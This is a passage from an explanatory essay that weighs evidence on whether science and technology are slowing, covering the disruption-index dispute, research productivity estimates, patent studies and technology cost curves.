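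A further test avoids this problem by using ranks throughout. Park and colleagues used the ready-made scores in SciSciNet, which leave out papers without references, and found that the average paper's rank fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same kind of scale, the share of women on research teams rose by 13.6 points and team size by 28. This is good evidence that missing references do not explain the whole decline, but it does not rule out other changes in how scientists cite as a cause.

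The two sides also criticise each other's data. Park and colleagues say that SciSciNet contains nearly three times as many papers without references as their own sample, partly because Holst and his colleagues kept all fields and all types of document. According to INSEAD, one in five works in the Holst sample is not research, and these include editorials, obituaries and even children's books, which have no references in the first place. Of the 100 papers in the hand check, Park and colleagues found 48 in the Web of Science. The references of 45 were properly recorded there, and their own analysis had excluded the other three. The check therefore proves that SciSciNet has lost many references, but it is much weaker evidence about the Web of Science, the database behind the original finding. However, Holst and his colleagues found that the decline in the Web of Science also almost vanishes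 when they remove the papers that score 1. This test is cruder than the one on SciSciNet because it removes any truly disruptive papers along with the faulty records.

The third argument is about the simulations in the 2023 article, for which Park, Leahey and Funk shuffled citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. If the real scores fell further than the shuffled ones, the decline could not come only from the growing number of citations. Holst and his colleagues plotted the averages and found that the shuffled scores fell almost exactly like the real ones. They attributed this to papers without references, which still have none after shuffling. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling also largely preserves R, which would produce similar curves anyway. When they dropped R from the formula, the real scores still fell and the shuffled ones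 stayed flat. Because shuffling preserves several features of the data, the similar curves cannot show which of them is responsible.

### What remains disputed

Nature published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026, almost three years after Holst and his colleagues submitted the critique. The published title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, is more cautious than that of the preprint, which called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline. Holst's co-author Vincent Ginis told VUB that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

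The dispute is still not fully resolved, according to Curry (2026) in *Meta Morsels 3*. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that Holst and his colleagues say they reconstructed the original use of the Web of Science and that their critique holds there too. Funk replied that they did the reconstruction improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right, because the database's owner doesn't let researchers share the records. Curry and Waltman decline to take sides, but they think open data would have made it much easier for both groups to test each other's claims.

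Citation inflation would be a problem even if the records were perfect. Scientists now have far more papers to cite, and their reference lists have grown longer. A later paper with a longer list is more likely to cite both a study and one of the study's references, which moves the later paper from F to B, as in the third row of the table above. It is also more likely to cite one of those references without the study, which adds to R. The average score can therefore fall even if papers are as original as ever.

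Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tried to correct for this. According to The Economist, they claim that disruption may have risen between 2005 and 2015. Funk and his co-authors object that the data start in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline, and exclude papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations. Those exclusions could remove some of the most disruptive work, though requiring at least ten references also removes the faulty records. Because the data don't cover 1945 to 1995, the result shows at most that the decline may have ended.

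Macher, Rutzer and Weder found that the patent data were also incomplete. According to Petersen's 2024 preprint, the data behind the 2023 article lacked many patent citations near both the beginning and the end of the period. Missing references make a patent look more disruptive than it is, because later patents that cite both the patent and its references can be wrongly counted in F. If early patents are missing more references than later ones, that alone makes average measured disruption fall over time. With the missing citations restored, disruption increased in several technology fields central to the digital revolution, which are among the most important fields for the claim that technology is speeding up.

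It is also unclear whether the index identifies important work. Nobel-winning papers and landmark patents score higher on average, but when Leibel and colleagues compared papers' scores with their authors' own ratings of how groundbreaking they were, they found no correspondence. Authors may be poor judges of their own work, but earlier comparisons with expert opinion also gave mixed results. One reason may be that most breakthroughs do not overturn anything. In a study of 335 articles behind Science magazine's "Breakthrough of the Year" awards, which Leibel and colleagues describe, 77% answered a known question in line with existing theory, and only 11% challenged earlier work. An index based on breaks with the past could miss most of the breakthroughs that did not challenge earlier work.

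High scores may be misleading too, at least in the social sciences. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises a paper by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that a high score there usually comes from something like noise, because authors give old ideas new names, leave out relevant citations, or work in groups that ignore each other. A paper that renames an old idea without citing its source can score as a break with the past on the index, and would also add a new concept to the title counts.

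In an interview that Curry quotes, Funk himself says that citations, though useful for some purposes, are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

### An inventory of 105 studies

Agreement among many databases and formulas could be convincing even if one of them is unreliable. For *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 105 studies with evidence on the question. They found 1,587 works that cite four influential papers on the disruption index, then added more by hand. They kept studies with original data on how disruption changed over time, regardless of the direction of change, and left out studies of related subjects such as novelty and economic growth.

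The large majority of the 105 studies report a decline. Of the 21 entries at the top of the table, all from 2025 and 2026, 19 show a decline, one shows an increase and one no clear change. Exceptions elsewhere in the table include fetal surgery, AI research after 2014, and highly disruptive patents after 2008, especially in information technology. Wu and colleagues note that many exceptions come from young or fast-changing fields, a pattern they would not expect from data errors alone.

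The inventory is not neutral, since three of its five authors are Park, Leahey and Funk. The five wrote short notes on some of the studies, including objections to the result by Petersen and his colleagues. INSEAD's announcement refers to more than 100 "independent" studies, but the table includes Park, Leahey and Funk's own reply to Holst. It also lists separately two papers by Li and colleagues that both analyse 41 million papers from the same database over the same years.

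Studies that share a measure can share its errors, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. The inventory lists 20 studies that use Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, and seven that use SciSciNet, which grew out of it. Park and colleagues criticise SciSciNet for its many missing references. If those gaps undermine Holst's analysis, they could also undermine some of the studies that agree with Park's. Citation inflation can affect all citation-based studies, including those that use excellent data.

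Some entries also provide only weak evidence for a general decline. One finds that AI researchers produce less disruptive work after they move from universities to companies, which is a finding about careers. Another finds that mobile phone manufacturers' first product lines were their most disruptive. A third finds that earlier car models score higher than later ones in data from 2014 to 2023. The first models in that data have no recorded predecessors, which could raise their scores much as missing references do for papers.

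The most useful entries measure science or technology without citations. Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of US patents and found that the patents' average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies looked at how often new firms displace established ones. Missing references can't explain these results, which make it harder to dismiss the whole decline as an error. But the results concern patents and companies, so they cannot confirm a decline in the content of scientific papers. The inventory also counts studies of Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, which are even less relevant to that question.

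### A falling average in a growing literature

Even if the decline is real, scientists may be making as many breakthroughs as they used to, because the average score also falls when the number of ordinary papers grows. INSEAD's own summary is that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature.

One of the two papers by Li and colleagues in the inventory found that the share of papers with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. If annual publications grew by 5% a year over that period, they would have increased about 15-fold, and the number with a score above zero about sixfold. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same for six decades. The 2023 article had also found this, although the headlines were mostly about the average. Someone could therefore use the same index to argue that disruptive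 science is declining, growing or stable, depending on whether they look at the average score, the number of papers above zero or the number near the top.

The stable number of highly disruptive papers is probably the closest of these to what people mean by a steady supply of breakthroughs. It implies neither acceleration nor collapse. With the same number added every year, the total keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. However, the count has the same problems as the index it is based on. If records with missing references inflate the count for the early decades, the true number of highly disruptive papers added each year has risen.

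The same arithmetic would apply if AI helped write many more papers. If most of them were routine, the average score would fall even if scientists made as many breakthroughs as before, or somewhat more. A falling average would then be poor evidence that AI had failed to speed up science. Judging whether discoveries are getting harder to make requires comparing them with the people and money that went into them, rather than with the number of papers published.

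## How much research each advance takes

A field can keep improving at the same rate while using more and more people and money. To detect this, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the growth rate of an outcome by the research effort behind it, a ratio it calls research productivity. If 100 researchers raise wheat yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 researchers to do the same, research productivity has halved.

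"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort in researchers rather than dollars. It divides R&D spending, including equipment and materials, by the average wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. A lab with 100 researchers on $50,000 each spends $5 million a year. If wages double, it spends $10 million but still has 100 researchers, so its measured effort stays the same. Without this step, research would seem to become less productive just because wages had risen.

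Bloom and colleagues were testing a theory that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, in which a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the paper with Bloom, objected in 1995 that this didn't fit the twentieth century. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay for the Roots of Progress website, recounts that the number of American scientists and engineers in R&D rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, while growth in income per person did not rise nearly as much. Defenders of constant research productivity answered that the extra researchers might have spread out over a growing number of products, so that the number working on each product, and the progress they made, stayed the same. To test this, Bloom and colleagues had to look at individual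 products.

Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, attributes the paper's fame less to this test than to the pattern it found in very different fields.

### Computer chips

Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. The working-paper version, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), sets out the calculation in detail:

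1. Doubling every two years amounts to growth of about 35% a year if it compounds continuously (41% if it compounds once a year). Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.
2. They add up the relevant R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers and divide it by the wage. Research effort rose by a factor of 18.
3. If effort in 1971 is 1, research productivity was 35 / 1 = 35 in that year and 35 / 18 = 1.9 in 2014. It fell by an average of 6.8% a year, which means that it halved about every ten years.

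Firms needed 18 times as much research effort to keep growth at the same rate. In Romer's model, where growth is proportional to the number of researchers, that increase would have made growth 18 times as fast.

The size of the decline depends on whose research is counted. Under the narrowest definition, which uses patents to estimate how much of each firm's R&D concerned semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of 8. Under the broadest, it fell by a factor of 26. Intel's R&D alone would give a factor of 347, but Intel was a young company in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research. Leaving out early researchers makes the later increase in research look larger than it was, so Bloom and colleagues included firms such as Fairchild that are no longer household names.

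### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues compared this growth with two measures of research effort. One covers only research on better seeds, and the other also includes research on protecting crops, such as with pesticides. The table shows some of their results. β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves, and the next section relies on it.

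| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 times higher | 18 times lower | 0.2 |
| Corn, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 23 times higher | 52 times lower | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3 times higher | 12 times lower | 4.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 times higher | 1.7 times higher | −0.9 |
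| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9 times higher | 5 times lower | – |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 times higher | 41 times lower | 3.4 |

Cotton is the exception, but only under the broader measure. With seed research alone, its research productivity fell by a factor of 3.8.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues used absolute gains instead of percentages. They counted the new drugs that American regulators approved each year. That number has shown little trend, while the industry's research effort grew ninefold. Research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007 and then partly recovered.

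They also estimated the years of life saved as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell. In the mid-1980s, the gain per clinical trial on cancer was more than eight years of life per 100,000 people. By 2006 it was just over one. However, research productivity had risen in the decade before the mid-1980s, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. These results are less reliable than those for chips because they measure effort by the number of publications or clinical trials. Researchers now publish more papers each, so a rise in publications overstates the rise in effort. When effort is measured by all publications, research productivity for cancer fell by a factor of only 1.2 in 31 years.

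Research productivity could fall in every field and still hold steady overall if new fields kept replacing exhausted ones, as electricity followed steam and semiconductors followed the combustion engine. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. By this measure, research productivity for the US economy as a whole fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Most of the decline comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower TFP growth adds less than a factor of two.

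### The idea production function

Economists describe the link between research and technology with an idea production function. The version that allows for both duplicated work and growing difficulty is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or TFP.
- S is research effort.
- α is a constant that sets how much growth a given amount of research produces to begin with.
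- λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to add researchers at a given time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If they partly duplicate each other's work, λ is lower, and at 0.5 it takes four times as many to double growth.
- β (beta) measures how much harder further growth becomes as technology improves. If β is 0, it gets no harder, which is Romer's assumption. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same researchers can achieve.

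If β is above zero, research productivity falls as technology improves. Growth can nevertheless stay constant if effort rises fast enough to make up for it. For growth to be constant, S^λ × A^(−β) must be constant too. If S grows at a rate g_S and A at a rate g_A, then S^λ grows at λ × g_S and A^(−β) shrinks at β × g_A. The two must cancel, so λ × g_S = β × g_A, and the steady growth rate is

g_A = λ × g_S / β

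Bloom and colleagues mostly set λ to 1, then calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth rate of the technology. For chips, β is about 7 / 35 = 0.2. With effort growing at 6.8% a year, the formula gives steady growth of 6.8 / 0.2 = 34%, close to the actual 35%. β comes from the same data, so this agreement isn't evidence for the model.

For the US economy, β is 3.4 and effort grew by 4.3% a year, which is enough to sustain TFP growth of about 1.3% a year. Actual TFP growth averaged about 1.5% but slowed over the period, because holding it at 1.5% would have required effort to grow by 3.4 × 1.5 = 5.1% a year.

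Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, yet β is far lower for chips because chips improved so much. Each doubling of the number of transistors requires 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as many researchers to keep up the pace, but the industry went through more than twenty doublings in 43 years. TFP takes about 46 years to double at 1.5% a year, and each doubling requires 2^3.4, or more than ten times, the research effort. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra research worthwhile, since nearly every industry uses them.

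### What happens if effort stops growing

If research effort stayed constant, technology would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. Solving the equation for constant S gives a growth rate of g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t) after t years, where g₀ is the initial rate. With the figures for the US economy, growth would fall from 1.5% to 0.75% in about 20 years and halve again in another 39 years. For chips, the first halving would take about 14 years.

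A one-time increase in research effort speeds up technological growth only temporarily, while a permanent speedup requires effort itself to grow faster. If the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then grows at its old rate, the growth rate of technology jumps and gradually returns to where it was. The level of technology ends up 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been. With λ = 1, this is about 23% higher for the US economy and 32 times as high for chips, where β is much smaller.

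In a review of this kind of model, Jones (2022) calculates long-run growth by multiplying the strength of increasing returns in the economy, which corresponds to λ/β in the equation above, by the growth rate of research effort. A country can increase its research effort for decades by raising the share of its workers who do research, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Once the share stops rising, effort can grow only as fast as the population, unless something other than people does the research.

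The Roots of Progress essay argues from this that ideas becoming harder to find does not by itself imply stagnation. That is correct as long as research effort keeps growing fast enough, but the equation alone doesn't determine whether it will.

### Percentages and absolute gains

Critics of Bloom and colleagues object that when progress is measured in percentages, research productivity appears to fall even if researchers add as much knowledge each year as before. Suppose a library has 100,000 books and ten buyers who each add 410 books a year, so the collection grows by 4.1% a year. Once it reaches 200,000 books, the same ten buyers, still adding 410 books each, increase it by only 2.05% a year. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, the buyers are now half as productive.

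For chips, the answer depends on whether progress is measured by the number of transistors added or by percentage growth. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the yearly increase in the number of transistors per chip was about 1.16 million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Research effort rose only 18-fold, so each researcher added about 64,000 times as many transistors. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, similarly argues that because chips had become some 32 million times as dense as in 1970, it is hardly surprising that doubling the density again takes more researchers than doubling it the first time.

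Bloom and colleagues concede that they chose the unit for convenience and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the right question to ask about acceleration. It is much less clear that their results show a shortage of ideas in the ordinary sense of the word.

The idea production function also shows when it matters whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms. Multiplying it by A gives the absolute gain per year, α × S^λ × A^(1−β). If λ is 1, the absolute gain per researcher rises as technology improves when β is below 1, stays the same when β is 1, and falls when β is above 1. Chips have a β of 0.2, so the critics are right that absolute gains per researcher have grown. In data on American listed companies, Bloom and colleagues found a β of about 1 for sales growth, which means each researcher adds about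 as much as before and only the percentage gain per researcher has declined.

The objection fails for the US economy and for most of the crops, where β is well above 1. Yields only about doubled, so research productivity for corn, measured against seed research, would still have fallen to roughly a twenty-fifth of its old level if gains were counted in bushels instead of percentages.

### Guzey's criticisms of the case studies

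Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing units between cases. Crop yields have risen by a fairly constant number of bushels or pounds a year, yet the paper measures their growth in percentages. For medicine it switches to years of life, on the grounds that life expectancy rises in a straight line. If researchers choose whichever unit makes past progress look constant, any increase in effort appears as a fall in research productivity, however quickly the field advances.

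This is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". The cases measure different things, so a fivefold fall in one isn't equivalent to a fivefold fall in another. But it doesn't show that the declines are artefacts. In crops the more favourable unit would make little difference, and for the whole economy Bloom and colleagues used measured growth rather than assuming it was constant.

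The alternatives that Guzey and colleagues propose for medicine also have problems. They calculate that research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 1.9 if the paper had used percentage gains in life expectancy, and risen by a factor of 1.2 if it had treated life expectancy as the logarithm of the number of ideas. The logarithmic scale counts each extra year of life expectancy as more ideas than the previous one. That may be realistic, since old people are much more likely to die in any given year, but it means assuming in advance that progress gets harder and giving researchers credit for the added difficulty.

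They also argue that studies of single technologies can't settle the general question. Someone who studied gears or vacuum tubes in an earlier century could not have foreseen the transistor, and might have concluded that ideas for improving computing were running out. The whole-economy figures avoid this problem only if TFP measures innovation well, and Guzey and colleagues think it is a terrible measure.

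### Overstated research effort

Research productivity will also appear to fall if measured effort grows faster than real effort. The series for the US economy is especially broad. It is mainly R&D but also includes spending on software, books, music and films, because the national accounts group all of these together as intellectual property. Some R&D may not aim at better technology either. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research to protect their market position, which would lower research productivity without making ideas any scarcer.

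Only very large errors could account for the whole decline. Even the narrowest count of chip research shows an eightfold fall in research productivity. Duplicated work doesn't explain the decline either. To allow for it, Bloom and colleagues consider halving the growth rate of research effort, which they call an extreme adjustment. For chips, this reduces the rise in effort from 18-fold to about 4.2-fold, and research productivity still falls by a factor of about 4.2. Ideas borrowed from other fields, such as materials science, would mostly make the decline look smaller, because they improve chips without adding to the industry's own effort.

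The data on listed companies are weaker. They show research productivity falling by roughly 9 or 10% a year, but they cover only firms that report R&D. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm's sales or other measure of output shrank, though including them, with low or negative growth reset to 1%, barely changes the result. In addition, a company's sales growth can slow because a competitor has a better product, even if its own researchers are doing as well as ever.

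### Patents per dollar

All these calculations infer the supply of ideas from growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, instead study two steps separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth. They linked patent records to confidential census data on American firms from 1977 to 2021. They find the familiar gap, with R&D roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

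The gap did not come from the first step. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017, as did citations to those patents from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, based on the 2025 version of the study, patents per dollar rose by about 50% and breakthroughs per dollar tripled. The essay adds that the ratio of patents to R&D varies too much between firms to be sure that it rose, though a large fall seems unlikely.

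Earlier economists found that patents per researcher had declined, and Fort and colleagues find the same for patents per dollar among listed companies. But listed companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12% as firms in information and professional services took their place. Studies limited to manufacturers or listed companies therefore miss a growing part of American invention.

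Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on R&D typically got about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. In the idea production function, this resembles a rise in λ, the effect of adding researchers. A high β would instead appear as fewer patents for the same R&D in later years. Using several measures of patents and of research spending, they found a clear long-term decline of this kind in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.

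In the second step, Fort and colleagues compared the growth of a firm's stock of patents with the growth of its sales per worker over five years. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also became more productive faster, and this link did not weaken over time. The part of productivity growth that they could not predict from patents and the other firm characteristics they included declined, especially after 2002. They conclude that firms' own ideas have kept contributing to growth while something else has slowed it.

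### A failure of markets

Asterisk's essay suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas. In an industry with two firms of equal size, one making 120 units per worker and the other 80, the average is 100. If the better firm grows until it employs three-quarters of the workers, the average rises to 110 without any new invention. The essay cites Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity inside the average American firm kept growing as before, but that less productive firms gained market share. If this is why growth slowed, the growth rate divided by research effort would fall even if researchers were as inventive as ever.

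It would also explain why the stock market now values the average patent less than it used to, which Fort and colleagues found by looking at how share prices react when a firm receives a patent. A simpler explanation is that the average patent is worth less. Their finding that patents still predict growth is evidence against this, though firms with good management or rising demand may both patent more and grow faster.

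### Whether patents can stand in for ideas

Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, as they are of technological progress, because firms can split one invention into several patents and patent offices can become more lenient. Fort and colleagues allow for changes that affect all firms in the same five-year period. But if ideas became harder for everyone to find while patents became easier to get, the two changes could cancel out in their estimates. The breakthrough measure reduces this concern, but the steep decline that Bowen and colleagues found in patent texts adds to it.

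Many ideas also never become patents. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patentable ideas may have become easier to find while more important ones became harder to find, but they think the steady link between patents and growth makes this less of a concern. They also suggest that growth may be missing partly because firms learn less from each other's ideas. If so, research has become less useful to the economy even though each firm still gains as much from its own patents, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues claim.

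Rising patents per dollar are also consistent with falling research productivity in percentage terms. Suppose the stock of patents quadruples while the number of new patents per researcher rises by 50%. In Romer's model, new patents per researcher would have quadrupled too, because every researcher can build on all earlier ideas. The 50% rise instead implies a β of about 0.7. Each researcher produces more patents than before, but a constant number of researchers would increase the stock by a smaller percentage every year. Since Fort and colleagues tie a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patents, steady growth would still need more and more research.

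The market explanation also can't account for all the case studies. If farmers are slow to buy better seeds, yields will stagnate despite good research, but the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on whether the best firms gain market share. However, the result for chips depends the most on measuring progress in percentages. New drugs avoid both problems, because Bloom and colleagues counted approvals, whether or not the drugs sold well. Each approval still took about five times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1970. Stricter rules for clinical trials could be part of the reason, and some of the newer drugs may be worth several of the old ones.

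## How fast individual technologies improve

The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years while the industry's research effort grew 18-fold. The doubling rate matters more than the research effort for predicting how good chips will be in ten years. Engineers track such trends with performance curves, which plot a technology's cost or performance against time or the amount produced. Researchers have collected these curves for dozens of technologies. If technology in general is speeding up, the curves should show improvement rates rising over time.

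### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction about transistors, but researchers now use the name for any technology whose performance rises, or whose cost falls, by a constant percentage per year. Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production. It relates cost to cumulative production, meaning all the units that anyone has made so far. Each doubling of that total lowers the cost of a unit by the same percentage. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, write it as

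c ∝ y^(−α)

where c is the cost of a unit, y is cumulative production, and α sets how fast costs fall. A typical α is 0.32, which means that each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. If the 100th aircraft costs $1 million, the 200th costs $800,000 and the 400th costs $640,000.

Under Moore's law costs fall over time, while under Wright's law they fall only if factories keep producing. But when cumulative production grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals, so Wright's law also makes costs fall by the same percentage every year. If cumulative production y grows as e^(rt), then cost c falls as e^(−αrt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of αr. With an α of about 0.32 and cumulative production that doubles every two years, costs fall by about 10.6% a year.

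Real technologies come very close to meeting this condition. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that the two laws forecast costs almost equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found much the same for 51 products. Wright's law can forecast clearly better only if production grows irregularly, but for most products it grows smoothly. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) ranks the two laws as the best statistical methods for forecasting average global costs, based on tests of about 60 technologies.

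Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions when production departs from its past trend. If a government pays for millions of extra solar panels, Wright's law predicts that the extra production will make panels cheaper, while Moore's law predicts that it will have no effect on their price. Past data can't easily show which is right, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. Wartime data are more informative because governments raise production for reasons other than price. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, which found that growing production and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

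### Testing whether rates stay constant

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. Crude oil and nuclear electricity were among the 13 they dropped, so their results describe technologies that improve rather than all technologies.

They model the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift:

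log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the constant yearly change, and it is negative when costs fall. Shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, the best forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average change over the past m years and extend it τ years into the future. If the shocks are independent of each other, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

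τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, because the effect of an error in the yearly rate grows with each year of the forecast. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the sum is 20 + 80 = 100 with five years of data and 20 + 25 = 45 with 16 years. Longer records help only if the drift is constant.

Farmer and Lafond then tested the model by forecasting from many different past years, using only the five most recent yearly changes each time. They compared 6,391 forecasts, made up to 20 years ahead, with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the predicted pace. They were larger than independent yearly shocks would produce, but the model matched them once it allowed for good years being more likely after good years.

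When Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to 16 years, their forecast errors shrank roughly as they should if each technology improves at a constant rate. If rates were generally rising, the older data would make the forecasts too pessimistic. But at the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few records are long enough to test this. These results are evidence against a general acceleration within individual technologies, at least over a decade or two. The data cover some periods better than others, because many of the records are for chemicals and come from a book published in 1972.

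Rates of improvement differ enormously between technologies. Costs fell by an average of about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar panels, 39% for transistors, and 57% for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks.

Even a good forecast of solar panel prices is uncertain. The price per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, to $0.82. Extending the trend to 2030 gives a central forecast of about $0.15, but Farmer and Lafond estimate about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

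Noise also makes a real speedup hard to detect. The typical yearly shock for solar panels is about 15%, so a five-year average can easily differ from the true rate by seven percentage points. If progress sped up from 10% to 17% a year, we could not reliably distinguish the change from luck with only five years of prices.

Trends can also break or end. Farmer and Lafond found several breaks in their data, and *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* forecasts that wind power will stop getting cheaper at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

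### Estimating rates for 1,757 technologies

Researchers have reliable measurements for only about 30 of the technology domains that Singh and colleagues define, and these cover less than 15% of US patents. A domain is a group of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. To estimate rates for the rest, Singh and colleagues used patent citations:

1. They sorted 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into domains. The patent office had classified each patent under both an American and an international system, and a domain consists of patents that share a class in each. They kept the 1,757 domains with at least 100 patents, which contain 97% of all the patents.
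2. They scored each patent's centrality, or how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. A computer compared this with 1,000 shuffled versions of the citation network and ranked the patent from 0 to 1 among those of the same year.
3. For the 30 technologies with measured rates, they fitted a curve that relates the rate to the average centrality of the patents, X. Apart from a small correction, it is e^(6.22X − 4.97). A domain with an average centrality of 0.4 improves by about 8% a year, one at 0.5 by 16%, and one at 0.6 by 29%.
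4. They applied the same curve to all the other domains.

The reasoning is that a technology in the middle of the network can borrow advances from many others. As MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports, the estimates run from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for a group of systems that exchange information. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year. The preprint, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, gives an average of 19%. These are some of its estimates:

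| Domain | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Candles | 2.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Routing in computer networks | 113.9% |
| Data management | 178.1% |

The highest estimates are the least reliable. Measured rates range from 3 to 65% a year (Basnet and Magee 2016, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*), so any higher estimate extrapolates beyond the data. Nearly all the domains above 65% are software, whose performance researchers have rarely measured over long periods. The top of the ranking is also unstable, since a different domain came first in the preprint, with 228.8%. Even among the 30 measured technologies, centrality explains only about two-thirds of the variation in rates (on a logarithmic scale).

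The finding that most technologies improve slowly is more reliable, because most of the estimates for slow domains fall within the measured range and their distribution is similar to that of Farmer and Lafond's directly measured costs. But the method can't detect acceleration, because it assumes exponential improvement and gives each domain a single rate for the whole period.

Singh and colleagues also found that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. They conclude that advances borrowed from other fields matter more than effort within a domain. Patents are a rough measure of effort, though, and the centrality scores already adjust for some differences in the size of patent classes.

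### Why rates differ

McNerney and colleagues explain the differences with a model of a product made of many parts. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version, which also changes the costs of the parts connected to it. The inventor keeps the change only if it lowers their combined cost. As the parts get cheaper, a random change is less likely to be an improvement, so each improvement tends to take more attempts.

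Connections between parts slow improvement, because a change that improves one part may make another worse. In the simplest version of the model, if no part affects any other, each doubling of the number of attempts at improvement halves the cost. If changing one part also affects two others, each doubling cuts the cost by only about 21%, close to the typical value in Wright's law. When some parts are harder to improve than others, the hardest ones eventually make up most of the cost.

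Basnet and Magee use the same idea to explain why information technology improves so quickly. Engineers can often divide chips and software into modules and change one without disturbing the others, whereas in an engine, heat, weight and power connect nearly every part. They attribute the exponential shape of improvement to inventors combining existing ideas, since a larger stock of ideas offers more combinations. Their model also includes scaling laws, which describe, for example, how much a device's performance changes as it shrinks.

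### Constant rates and a rising average

The average rate of improvement across technologies can rise even if each technology improves at its own constant rate. Suppose a company spends 10% of its budget on a technology that improves by 40% a year and 90% on one that improves by 5%. Weighted by spending, the average improvement is 8.5% a year. If the faster technology's share grows to 30% and both rates stay the same, the average rises to 15.5%.

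This kind of acceleration is limited, because the average rate of improvement can never exceed the rate of the fastest technology. It can also reverse if buyers spend a smaller share of their money on technologies that keep getting cheaper, which would shift weight in the average back to the slow ones.

### Faster-than-exponential growth in computing

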